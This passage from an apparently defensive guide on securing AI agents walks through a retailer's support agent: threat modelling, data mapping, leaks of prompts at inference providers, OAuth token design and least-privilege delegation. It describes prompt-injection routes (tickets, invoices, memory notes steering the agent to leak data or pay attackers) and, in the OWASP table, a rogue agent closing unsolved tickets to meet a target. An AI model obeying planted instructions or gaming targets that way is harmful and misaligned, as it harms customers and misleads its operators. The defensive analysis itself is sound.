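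The study also suggests that a system's basic architecture may be an exception to its result. On an aircraft carrier, for example, a bad early decision about the ship's design may be too expensive to change, while the software for its radar displays can develop more freely. The retailer's agent is a small project, like most in the sample, but choosing which services share a context is an architectural decision. The study doesn't settle whether the size of the project or the kind of decision matters more.

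### The argument without the multiplier

Newer data do little to fill the gap. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industry case study, describes a company that moved some checks earlier, including reviews of data models and interface designs before implementation. The paper deliberately makes no claim about whether the number of defects changed. Wayne read a range of older research and tentatively concluded that the most expensive bugs tend to be design problems, but had not vetted all the papers behind that view.

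Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that companies tend to fix the easiest security flaws first, so the flaws that remain are disproportionately architectural. For example, a trust boundary in the wrong place between two services is hard to move because everything built behind it inherits the mistake. On this view, the retailer's late reviewer may well find the problem with the scheduler, but the company may add it to a list and launch anyway.

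Sistany supports this with Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, down from 38% the year before. Knowing about a flaw often doesn't lead to a fix. But the figures concern companies installing other people's patches, which is a different job from redesigning one's own system, and Sistany knows of no published cost breakdown that would test the argument directly.

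AI could also make late fixes less work. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks, although somebody had already located and described those flaws. If a coding agent can rebuild the booking tool in an afternoon, the effort of changing code later is a poor reason to settle data security in the first sprint.

But a later fix cannot retrieve data that has already left. Once the scheduling company holds a thousand customers' complaints, removing the notes field protects only later customers. The retailer can ask the company to delete its copies, but may be unable to confirm that it did. If the retailer kept no logs, no later fix can reconstruct what the agent did in its first month. These are better reasons for deciding early than any cost multiplier, because they hold even if changing the software is free.

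The arguments for settling security early don't apply equally to every kind of security work. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026), a position paper about labelling data for AI, gives three conditions under which early checks should be more cost-effective. Errors must be able to spread to later stages, require more rework when found late, and be detectable early.

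Excessive access meets all three, because anyone can see on the first day that a token gives access to the whole customer database. An agent's tendency to obey planted instructions doesn't meet the last one, since the team can't measure it until there is an agent to test. So the first sprint is the right time to limit what the agent can reach, though much of the work on its behaviour has to wait.

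According to the paper, the principle still needs testing in its own field, and it also needs testing for agents. The case for settling data security in the first sprint rests on reasoning about data and access. No study cited here compares agent projects that set their limits early with those that set them late.

### Starting narrow

Developers have two good objections to this. One is that they don't know in the first sprint what the agent will need. The retailer wanted an agent because it couldn't foresee every combination of requests, so a complete list of permissions written in advance would be guesswork.

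The team needs only a short starting list of fields and a procedure for adding to it. Starting this way means that most of the team's mistakes will be ones that somebody reports. For example, an agent that can't see delivery dates will fail on tickets about late parcels, so the team will notice within days and can add that field. Nobody would notice that the agent can see dates of birth it never uses, because that doesn't make anything fail.

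The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this approach, increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and reducing them after failures. In the retailer's first sprint, the agent might read invented tickets and customer records and draft replies that only the developers see. Later it might read three fields from a real customer's record, and a staff member would send each reply. Each addition would have its own requirement and check.

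The other objection is that early controls slow learning. A prototype is meant to show whether an idea works, and if it doesn't, a week spent on permissions is wasted. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* counters that teams with early security checks have fewer late surprises and so move faster overall. But this claim is about mature practice, and a team building its first agent is unlikely to have much of that.

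A prototype with invented data and no way to act on the outside world needs very few controls. The team can experiment freely in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes have no outside effects, and add controls when it wants to bring in real customers or real money. But invented tickets are tidier than real ones, so the team will learn less about how the agent handles angry or confused customers.

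The approach also depends on approving requests for more data quickly. NIST warns that people using consumer agents will keep sharing their passwords unless the secure way to grant access is also easy. The same probably applies inside a company. If approval for one extra field takes three weeks, developers will ask for the whole record at the start.

### Which tasks suit an agent at all

Somebody has to decide whether to use an agent for the task before the team decides what access the agent should have. The five governments' agencies advise organisations to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Until standards and testing methods mature, they advise putting containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency.

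AWS is more favourable, judging that even a conservative analysis shows the benefits of agents clearly outweigh the risks in many domains. It would let an agent take part in sensitive work from the start if fixed controls surround it and a person makes the final decision on actions such as starting a payment or sending sensitive information outside the company. The company could then loosen supervision of particular operations as evidence builds up, although AWS expects some limits to remain for the foreseeable future.

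They disagree mainly over whether controls can make a sensitive task suitable for an agent. The agencies rule out using an agent for such a task, while AWS divides the task into operations and restricts the dangerous ones. If the retailer followed the agencies' advice, it would handle the double charge through its ordinary refund page and perhaps use an agent to sort tickets that contain nothing sensitive. Under AWS's approach, the agent could look up the two charges and propose a £40 refund for a member of staff to approve.

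AWS has infrastructure to sell, and the rapid adoption of agents it cites is weak evidence that the benefits are greater. Adoption shows what buyers hope for, and NIST's account suggests that many of them have put off thinking about security. The agencies are also biased, because people will blame them for a breach but are unlikely to thank them for the hours an agent saves.

The agencies' guidance also fits poorly with its own advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks. It covers agents in critical infrastructure and defence, and it recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, which a low-risk agent would never take. The agencies seem to expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise. For a retailer that does so, AWS's division of work into operations is more useful, because looking up an order and paying out money need different limits even when they belong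 to the same ticket.

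## Mapping data, routes and threats before building

To set different limits for looking up an order and paying out money, the retailer's team has to know what data each operation touches and who can influence it. Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong with a system while it is still a design. For an agent, it has five steps:

1. List the kinds of data involved and how sensitive each one is.
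2. For every service, record what the agent reads, what it can change, who else can write there and where data can leave.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. Remove data that the task doesn't need.
5. Turn each remaining threat into a requirement with a test.

### Listing the data

Access tokens and passwords are the most sensitive data the retailer has, because anyone who reads one can use it. Card numbers come next, followed by personal data such as names, addresses, phone numbers and orders. The refund rules are confidential, since a fraudster could use them to learn which claims the retailer pays without checking. Delivery prices are already public on the website.

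Tickets are harder to grade because customers can write anything in them. Someone complaining about a late parcel may mention that it contained medicine, or paste in a card number to be helpful. The team should therefore grade free text by the most sensitive information people are likely to put in it, whatever the form asks for. Data can also be more sensitive in combination. A street address is not very sensitive on its own, but it is useful to a burglar when an agent's context places it beside a courier note saying "away until the 12th".

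The team also needs to ask what would happen if somebody altered the data. Leaking a customer's email address does limited harm, but an attacker who changes it to their own will receive everything the agent emails to that customer. The address therefore needs more protection against changes than against reading.

### Recording what each service allows

The table below describes the support agent as an early prototype, before the team has restricted any of its tools. The last three rows are easy to forget because people rarely think of them as services the agent uses.

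| Part of the system | What the agent reads | What it can change | Who else can write there | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Tickets and attachments | Nothing | Anyone | Nowhere directly |
| Customer records | Any customer's record | Nothing | Customers and staff | Nowhere directly |
| Email | Nothing | Sends messages | Nobody, since replies arrive as tickets | To any address |
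| Billing | Charges and refunds | Issues refunds | Billing staff | To the payment company |
| Scheduler | Free slots, replies and tool descriptions | Books calls | The scheduling company | To the scheduling company, including free-text notes |
| Memory | Saved notes | Adds notes | In effect, anyone who sends a ticket | Into the context of later tickets |
| Logs | Nothing | Adds entries | In effect, anyone who sends a ticket | To staff and any company that stores the logs |
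| Model provider | The model's output | Nothing | Whoever trains or runs the model | To the provider and anyone it forwards requests to |

The fourth column takes some thought. A developer might enter "nobody else" for memory, forgetting that strangers' tickets can influence the agent's notes. Tickets can also influence the logs, which matters if the retailer later has another agent check the logs for faults.

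### The company that runs the model

Unless the retailer runs the model on its own computers, it sends the context to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its servers and returns their output. Usually the whole context is sent at every step. The double-charge ticket needed four tool calls, so the program sent the context five times, once before each tool call and once after the last. The provider received the customer's complaint five times and their record four times. If the retailer uses an aggregator, which passes requests on to many providers, several companies could receive this data.

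In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, investigated what happens to prompts on this route. Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, planted secrets known as canary tokens, and the team watched for anyone using them. Each secret existed in only one place, so any use of it meant that someone had read that prompt (The Hacker News, *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, 2026). The credentials included keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, 2026).

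Attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference providers, starting in mid-July in the earliest case, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including requests the provider had rejected before the model ran. This suggests they were copying traffic as it arrived. They tried some of the keys in the stolen requests within hours. Real customers' requests went through the same systems, and Dragos concluded that the attackers had almost certainly copied those as well.

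Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, under which the provider is not supposed to store the prompt. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. The retailer could have chosen this setting, recorded it in its data map and still had its customers' complaints stolen.

Other data leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, individuals offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and read what buyers sent. One seller, on a home internet connection in France, entered planted passwords by hand. The Hacker News reports that another company was forwarding some of its router's traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, and that one of the planted keys arrived that way.

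A Chinese AI lab also opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. Some of these prompts had gone to US companies that resell the lab's models. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified the lab as MiniMax, though Dragos's own report doesn't name it.

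*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. MiniMax said it had turned this off on the routes it had identified and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

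An automatic scanner could account for most of the opened links, but one episode seems to have involved people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted a link from it in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links, like the one MiniMax describes, would also have been enough. Either way, a company kept at least part of a customer's prompt for weeks, which matters if the prompt contains a private link to the customer's documents.

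Three breached providers and one lab are weak evidence of how often an ordinary request leaks, and the two-thirds figure applies only to that lab's models. But the main findings have support beyond Dragos's own account, because MiniMax confirmed opening links and OpenRouter, a large aggregator, acted on the research.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for a particular model. Some belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and others lost the status as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

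OpenRouter is adapting the canary method to run such checks continually, and it is examining network paths for undisclosed forwarding. This suggests that its Zero Data Retention label previously depended largely on providers' promises. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it removed. It links to public notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but notes that not every affected provider has published one. A company that buys models through several intermediaries may therefore struggle to find out whether these incidents affected it.

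The data map should list every company that handles a request, including any the provider forwards it to. Contract terms and settings still help. OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to Zero Data Retention endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training is weaker, because it doesn't exclude providers that store prompts for other purposes. Dragos also recommends choosing providers directly, checking that privacy settings change where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

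Running an open model in-house would remove the provider from the map. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Dragos thinks running a model in-house is worthwhile for most teams only when the work is their most sensitive.

### Marking boundaries and removing data

Once the table is complete, the team can mark the trust boundaries. One is where text from strangers enters the context through a ticket, a customer's record or the scheduler's reply. Another is where data leaves for the scheduling company, the model provider or someone's inbox.

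There is also a boundary between the model and its tools, although the retailer controls the program on both sides. Since a planted instruction can change what the model requests, a tool should trust a request no more than the least trusted text in the context. In the notation used earlier, where aₜ is the model's request and cₜ is the context at step t,

trust(aₜ) = the minimum of trust(x) over every piece of text x in cₜ.

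The support agent starts every task by reading a ticket that anyone could have written, so under this rule its tools should never give its requests more trust than a stranger's.

Next, the team removes data the agent doesn't need, such as fields unrelated to support. It does this before writing any requirements, because a field the agent never receives needs no rule to protect it. The team can also replace data with the conclusion the agent needs. Ordinary code can compare the charges and pass the model the result, "this order has one duplicate charge of £40", without the payment history. For the booking tool described earlier, the model needs only confirmation that a phone number is on file.

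These changes also reduce the data that reaches the model provider, but they limit what the agent can do. It can't tell a customer which number the retailer will call, or detect that the number on file is missing a digit. The team may decide to show the model the last three digits, and can record that decision and the reason for it in the map.

The ticket itself has to stay, because the agent can't help customers without reading what they wrote. Most of the remaining threats start there.

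### What published threat lists add

STRIDE is the oldest of the widely used threat lists. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, and its name is made up of the initials of six kinds of threat. A team goes through all six at each trust boundary:

- **Spoofing:** someone opens a ticket in another customer's name.
- **Tampering:** a ticket leads the agent to save a false note in its memory.
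- **Repudiation:** a customer denies asking for a refund, and the logs show only that the agent issued it.
- **Information disclosure:** a complaint about a medical purchase reaches the scheduling company.
- **Denial of service:** a ticket keeps the agent working in circles until it has used up its budget. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "sponge attacks" of this kind, which deliberately consume computing power, memory or calls to outside services.
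- **Elevation of privilege:** a customer gets the agent to approve a refund that only a manager may approve.

STRIDE gives the team questions to ask but no information about agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, provides some of that information in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. The table compares the ten entries with the closest STRIDE categories. The matches are a matter of judgement, since neither list was written to fit the other.

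| OWASP entry | Closest STRIDE category | Example in the support workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Tampering | A ticket turns the agent to a different task. |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Elevation of privilege | The agent refunds an order that nobody disputed. |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Spoofing, elevation of privilege | A thief uses the agent's billing token. |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tampering | An attacker alters the scheduling company's tools. |
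| Unexpected code execution | Elevation of privilege | None, unless the agent can run code. |
| Memory and context poisoning | Tampering | A false note affects later tickets. |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofing, tampering | The main agent accepts a forged report from a billing sub-agent. |
| Cascading failures | Denial of service, in part | One wrong charge leads to a wrong refund, email and call. |
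| Human-agent trust exploitation | No close match | Staff approve a bad refund because the agent's explanation is convincing. |
| Rogue agents | No close match | The agent closes unsolved tickets to meet a target. |

A team working only from STRIDE could easily overlook the last two OWASP entries, which justifies using the newer list. But OWASP's agentic list has no separate entries for repudiation or information disclosure. The leaks that Dragos found at inference providers fit best under the supply chain, and a team thinking mainly about malicious tools might not look for them there.

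MITRE ATLAS, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out, and links them to case studies of incidents and research. It is most useful once the team has a particular threat in mind. If a developer doubts that anyone would bother to plant a false memory, a case study is more persuasive than a category name. ATLAS also shows how attackers combine techniques, whereas a top-ten list presents each threat separately.

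STRIDE, OWASP's list and ATLAS overlap a great deal. A false note planted through a ticket is tampering in STRIDE, memory and context poisoning in OWASP's list, and a form of context poisoning in ATLAS. The team should record it as one threat with one requirement, because three entries for the same problem would make the team think it had covered more than it has. A sensible order is to apply STRIDE at each boundary, check the results against OWASP's list, and then use ATLAS to decide which threats are realistic.

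### Routes the agent chooses at run time

Threat modeling with STRIDE normally starts with a diagram of how data moves through a system, but data in an agentic system doesn't follow a fixed route. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine tools in sequences nobody anticipated, turning minor errors into major problems. An outsider can also influence which tools an agent chooses, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

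With k tools, an agent can make kⁿ different sequences of n calls, so the number grows quickly as n increases. The support agent's four tools for looking up records, issuing refunds, booking calls and sending email give 4⁴ = 256 sequences of four calls, and 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences of ten. Most would be pointless, but a reviewer can't go through a million diagrams to find the dangerous sequences.

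A threat list covers kinds of harm but not the sequences of steps that lead to them. The team can avoid having to predict those sequences by writing requirements that apply at a single boundary, regardless of what happened earlier. For example, if the email tool never accepts an address from the model, the team doesn't need to work out which steps might lead the agent to supply one.

Some harms only arise from several calls combined. Suppose the billing system rejects any refund larger than the original payment. The customer with the double charge paid £40 twice, so the agent could issue two refunds of £40, each within the limit, and the customer would get the goods for free. The rule needs to limit the total refunded on the order to the amount the retailer overcharged. The team should look for this weakness whenever a requirement mentions a single payment, message or record.

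### Three requirements for the support agent

The table of services shows that anyone can write a ticket and that the prototype can send email to any address. Someone could therefore write a ticket instructing the agent to email a customer's details to a stranger. The first requirement is that **a ticket's text can never determine the address an email goes to**. To meet it, the team removes the address field from the email tool, and ordinary code takes the address from the account that opened the ticket.

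The better test calls the email tool directly with a different address and confirms that the program blocks the call. Submitting a ticket that asks for a reply to a different address and checking where the email goes is a weaker test, because it could pass only because the model did not follow the request that day. Blocking other addresses will inconvenience customers who have lost access to their old email account, and staff will have to help them.

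An attacker could still be a genuine customer, in which case the address on the account is their own. The first requirement doesn't stop the agent from sending them another customer's data if that data is in the context. Limits on which records the agent can open deal with part of this problem, but the agent's memory is another source. So the second requirement is: **"Notes from one customer's tickets never enter the context of another customer's ticket."**

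The program can meet this requirement by filing each note under a customer number and loading only the current customer's notes. To test it, the team saves a note containing a unique phrase for one invented customer, opens a ticket for another, and checks that the phrase is absent from the assembled context. With this design, the agent can no longer apply lessons from one customer's ticket to everyone else's. If a certain courier often loses parcels, for example, staff can add that to the standing instructions.

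The third requirement follows from the model provider's row and the Dragos study: **"No request to the model provider contains an access token or a card number."** The program that runs the tools can hold access tokens without putting them in the context. Card numbers are harder to keep out because customers paste them into tickets, so the program has to mask them before it assembles the context.

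Software can recognise most card numbers because the last digit is a checksum calculated from the others. A random string of digits passes this check one time in ten, so the filter will occasionally mask an order number of the same length. The test sends a ticket containing an invalid but correctly formatted card number and inspects the outgoing request. Passwords have no such pattern, so a filter will miss many of them, and for that reason the requirement doesn't include removing them.

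The team can also borrow Dragos's method and put canary credentials in some of its own requests, using a different credential for each provider. If anyone tries one, the retailer will know that a prompt has leaked and which provider received it.

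## Giving agents their own identities, credentials and permissions

Restricting the agent's tools protects the retailer only when requests go through those tools. Someone who steals the agent's access token for billing can bypass any limits in the refund tool by sending requests straight to the billing system. Each service must therefore check for itself who is making a request (authentication) and what that person or program may do (authorisation).

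### A separate identity for each agent

The quickest way to connect an agent to a service is to give it a person's login. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) ranks this practice above any new technical attack as the most pressing threat to agent systems. It includes accounts from identity specialists of private equity firms whose AI assistants read confidential deal documents under a partner's login, and of insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The paper names no firms and gives no figures, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

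If the support agent used a support worker's login, the logs would record every refund under that worker's name. After a fraudulent refund, an investigator couldn't tell whether the worker, the agent or a thief with the password had issued it. The retailer also couldn't block the agent without locking out the worker. Software that detects stolen accounts would also work less well, because it relies on each account having one user with fairly steady habits.

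NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. It sees a loss of accountability when people run an agent on their own computer under their own user account. The agent can then open anything the person can, and may take actions the person neither understood nor agreed to. For agents that have to run locally, NIST suggests a sandbox that limits which files and commands they can use.

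An agent's identity is usually based on a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's program keeps the private key and signs messages with it, and anyone with the public key can check a signature without being able to forge one. SPIFFE, an open framework that NIST and the OpenID Foundation recommend building on, issues such identities to running programs, so developers don't have to copy a secret into a configuration file.

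The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The retailer's registry might have only two entries, the support agent and a billing sub-agent, with a named person responsible for each. The comparison would reveal a test agent that a developer forgot to switch off.

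Nobody has settled what counts as the same agent. Two agents that use the same model with different instructions can behave very differently, and according to the OpenID Foundation, existing identity frameworks cannot represent that difference. It is also unclear whether an agent should keep its identity after an update. The retailer could issue a new identity whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools, so that the logs at least show which version acted.

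### How OAuth 2.0 delegates access

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Most people have seen it as the screen where they approve or refuse an app's access to their calendar. It is also the main way of authorising agents in MCP, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

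Suppose a support worker wants the agent to add customer calls to their online calendar.

1. The agent's program sends the worker to the calendar company's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. Here it asks only to add events.
2. The worker logs in on that page and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
3. The calendar company's authorisation server, the program that issues its tokens, returns a one-time code through the worker's browser.
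4. The agent's program exchanges the code for an access token, and in doing so proves that it is the program that made the original request.
5. The program attaches the token to each request it sends. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, was issued for this service and covers the action.

The worker can later withdraw the agent's access without changing their password.

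Most of the support agent's work doesn't fit this procedure because no user is present. A ticket may start the agent at 3 a.m., and the customer who wrote it has no authority to approve access to the billing system. OAuth handles such cases with the client credentials grant, in which the agent's program proves its own identity and receives a token in its own name.

That token reflects what the retailer allows its support agent to do in general. It doesn't limit the agent to the customer whose ticket is open, so the retailer has to add that limit separately. Ordinary code should take the customer number from the ticket system, because a number supplied by the model could have come from a planted instruction.

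### Tokens that last minutes and work in one place

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which means anyone holding one can use it. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have seen companies store agent tokens that stay valid for four months. The group recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes.

If a thief copies a token at a random moment, the token will remain valid for half its lifetime on average. That is 60 days for a token that lasts 120 days, but only two and a half minutes for one that lasts five minutes, or about 35,000 times less.

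The benefit disappears if the thief can keep getting new tokens. An OAuth server can also issue a refresh token, which a program exchanges for new access tokens so that users don't have to log in every few minutes. Refresh tokens often last much longer than access tokens, so they need at least as much protection as a password. The support agent doesn't need a refresh token for its ordinary work, since its program can prove its identity again whenever it needs an access token.

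Each token should also work at only one service. Otherwise the scheduling company, or someone who had broken into it, could take the token the agent used to book a call and try it on the billing system.

The model provider may not accept such tokens. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation's group found that most model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a long-lived API key for direct access. A company that has to use one can keep it in a gateway, a separate program that adds the key to the agent's requests before forwarding them to the provider.

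Short token lifetimes do not protect against an attacker who can forge new tokens. An authorisation server signs its tokens with a private key, and services accept any token with a valid signature. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, explains in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, because forged tokens look legitimate. Galluzzo advises companies to keep signing keys out of unsecured storage and destroy old keys after replacing them.

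*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* is NIST's guidance on token security, released as a draft in December 2025 (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) and in final form in September 2026 (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), it covers issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those that programs use to call one another. The guidance is for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, so the retailer doesn't have to follow it, but it could ask whether its own cloud provider does.

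### Token thefts in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies' customer databases. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft makes for company websites. Many of the affected companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025), by Google's threat intelligence team, dates the thefts to between 8 and 18 August. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers searched the stolen records, which included support cases, for further credentials such as passwords and cloud access keys. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens.

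The attackers stole Drift's credentials and used them to access Salesforce directly, so even a chat agent immune to prompt injection would not have stopped them. Okta, which sells identity software, reported that an attempt to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

One supplier, Salesloft, held tokens for hundreds of customers, so a single theft exposed all of them. A customer couldn't have prevented the theft, but it could have limited what its own token allowed. A chat agent that answers website visitors' questions probably doesn't need to export every support case.

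WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, three companies that provide services to software developers, disclosed hacks in early November 2026. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, links the breaches to hackers who harvest AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running models on somebody else's account. This is also credential theft, and it doesn't require manipulating an agent. The immediate harm differs from the Drift case, because a stolen token that only runs a model leaves its owner with a large bill but doesn't open a customer database.

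### What the newer standards add

Three additions to OAuth address weaknesses in ordinary access tokens.

**Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)** makes a stolen token useless without the matching private key. The agent's program creates a key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the program sends a proof signed with the private key, containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce a new proof, and an old proof won't work for a different request.

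DPoP might not have stopped the Drift thefts, because an attacker can take both the private keys and the tokens if a supplier stores them together. The OpenID Foundation's group therefore recommends keeping agents' credentials in protected hardware, which can sign messages without releasing the key. DPoP also doesn't protect against a manipulated agent, because the agent's own program will sign the harmful request.

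**Rich Authorization Requests** replace a broad scope with a structured description of the action a program needs to take. An ordinary scope might be "issue refunds", which covers any order and any amount. Under the newer standard, the program can request permission to refund up to £40 on one particular order, and the token it receives carries those details. The billing system still has to read and enforce them.

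A **transaction token** is a short-lived, signed record of a request and who started it. It is passed along with the request so that each program can check it. For example, a refund request might go from the support agent to a billing sub-agent, then to the billing system and on to a payment program. Ordinary tokens may let the payment program check only that the billing system is calling it, not who started the request.

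These standards are at different stages.

| Standard | Weakness it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Programs that need a user's password | In wide use, including in MCP |
| DPoP | Tokens that work for anyone who steals them | A published standard since 2023; the MCP extension for it was still a draft in March 2026 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Scopes that cover far more than the task | A published standard since 2023, but useful only where the service supports it |
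| Transaction tokens | Programs that can't see who started a request | Still in development; the OpenID Foundation's group found in March 2026 that few systems had implemented them |

NIST is also still working out how companies should combine such standards for agents. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series that began in August. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

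The project is starting with agents that companies run themselves, and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. If customers begin sending their own AI assistants to contact the retailer's support agent, the first version of the guide will be of limited help. NIST notes that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer, particularly if the agent has the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials for such agents, but this work is at an early stage.

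### Permissions that can only narrow

When the support agent hands a billing dispute to a sub-agent, the sub-agent needs permission to look up charges. The simplest solution is to pass on the main agent's token, but the sub-agent could then also send email and book calls. A safer rule is

Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∩ Rₖ₊₁,

where Pₖ is the set of permissions held by the agent at step k of the chain, Rₖ₊₁ is the set the next agent needs for its part of the job, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that are in both sets. However long the chain gets, no agent can have a permission that the one before it lacked. If the sub-agent asks for permission to change a customer's address, it won't get it, because the main agent can't do that either.

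The authorisation server has to apply this rule, since an agent under an attacker's influence might pass on all of its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges, and requiring an expiry time and a record for each delegation.

A similar rule addresses the confused deputy problem. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the attacker who has compromised a minor tool sends the agent carefully worded requests and gets it to do things an ordinary user couldn't. Unlike the attackers in the Drift case, this one doesn't need to steal credentials. The payment system receives a request from an agent that is allowed to approve payments, so it makes the payment.

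The payment system should instead have allowed only actions that both the agent and whoever was behind the request had permission to take. The minor tool had no permission to approve payments, so the payment would have failed. For this check to work, the payment system needs reliable information about the requester, which transaction tokens are meant to carry.

Checking the requester's permissions works only if the system has identified the right requester. Suppose a manager asks the agent to process this week's invoices, and one invoice contains a planted instruction to pay a different account. If the agent follows that instruction, the payment request passes the check because the manager started the task and may approve payments. Tokens can record who started the task, but not which text led the model to request the payment.

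It is also unclear whose permissions should apply when an agent works for a group. The OpenID Foundation's group gives the example of an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different access. If the agent may do only what all twelve may do, adding a trainee could stop it from working. If it may do whatever any of them may do, the trainee gains the finance director's access by asking the agent. Current frameworks have no way to express either choice. The retailer would be safer using the stricter rule and keeping its channels small.

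### A check at every request

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a central program decide anew whether to allow each action an agent attempts. Permissions can become out of date while the agent is working, as in the agencies' scenario with the compromised scheduling component.

When billing receives a refund request, for example, it would check with this program whether the support agent may refund £40 on this order for this ticket. The answer can change within a minute if someone closes the ticket or issues the refund by hand, or if the security team suspends the agent. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, gives services a standard way to request these decisions.

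Checking every request also lets the retailer cut off an agent immediately, without waiting for its tokens to expire. Because the agent has its own identity, nobody else loses access.

If the central program stops working, the services must either refuse every request or let them all through. Refusing is safer, but customers will have to wait for a reply. The checks also take time, but the double-charge ticket needs only four, and the delay is likely to be small compared with the time the model takes to choose each step.

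### Permissions for the support agent

The table below applies these choices to the retailer's agent. Each permission covers one open ticket and the customer who sent it. The lifetimes are examples, which the team should adjust after measuring how long tickets take.

| Service | What the agent may do | What the service refuses | Token lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Read the open ticket and its attachments | Reading other tickets, or editing any ticket | 10 minutes |
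| Customer records | Read the fields that support needs in this customer's record | Opening another record, or changing any field | 10 minutes |
| Billing | Refund the amount the retailer overcharged, less any earlier refund, to the original card | Larger refunds, other cards and changes to bank details | 2 minutes, one use |
| Email | Send a message to the address on the customer's account | Any other address, and reading the mailbox | 2 minutes, one use |
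| Scheduler | Book one call at a time the model chooses | Free-text notes, and access to other bookings | 2 minutes, one use |
| Memory | Read and add notes under this customer's number | Notes about other customers | 10 minutes |
| Logs | Nothing, because the surrounding program writes the entries | Reading, changing or deleting entries | No token |
| Model provider | Nothing directly, because a gateway holds the API key | Requests that don't come from the gateway | No token |

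The provider can enforce the last row only if it lets customers restrict where a key works. If it doesn't, the retailer has to rely on keeping the key secret and replacing it regularly.

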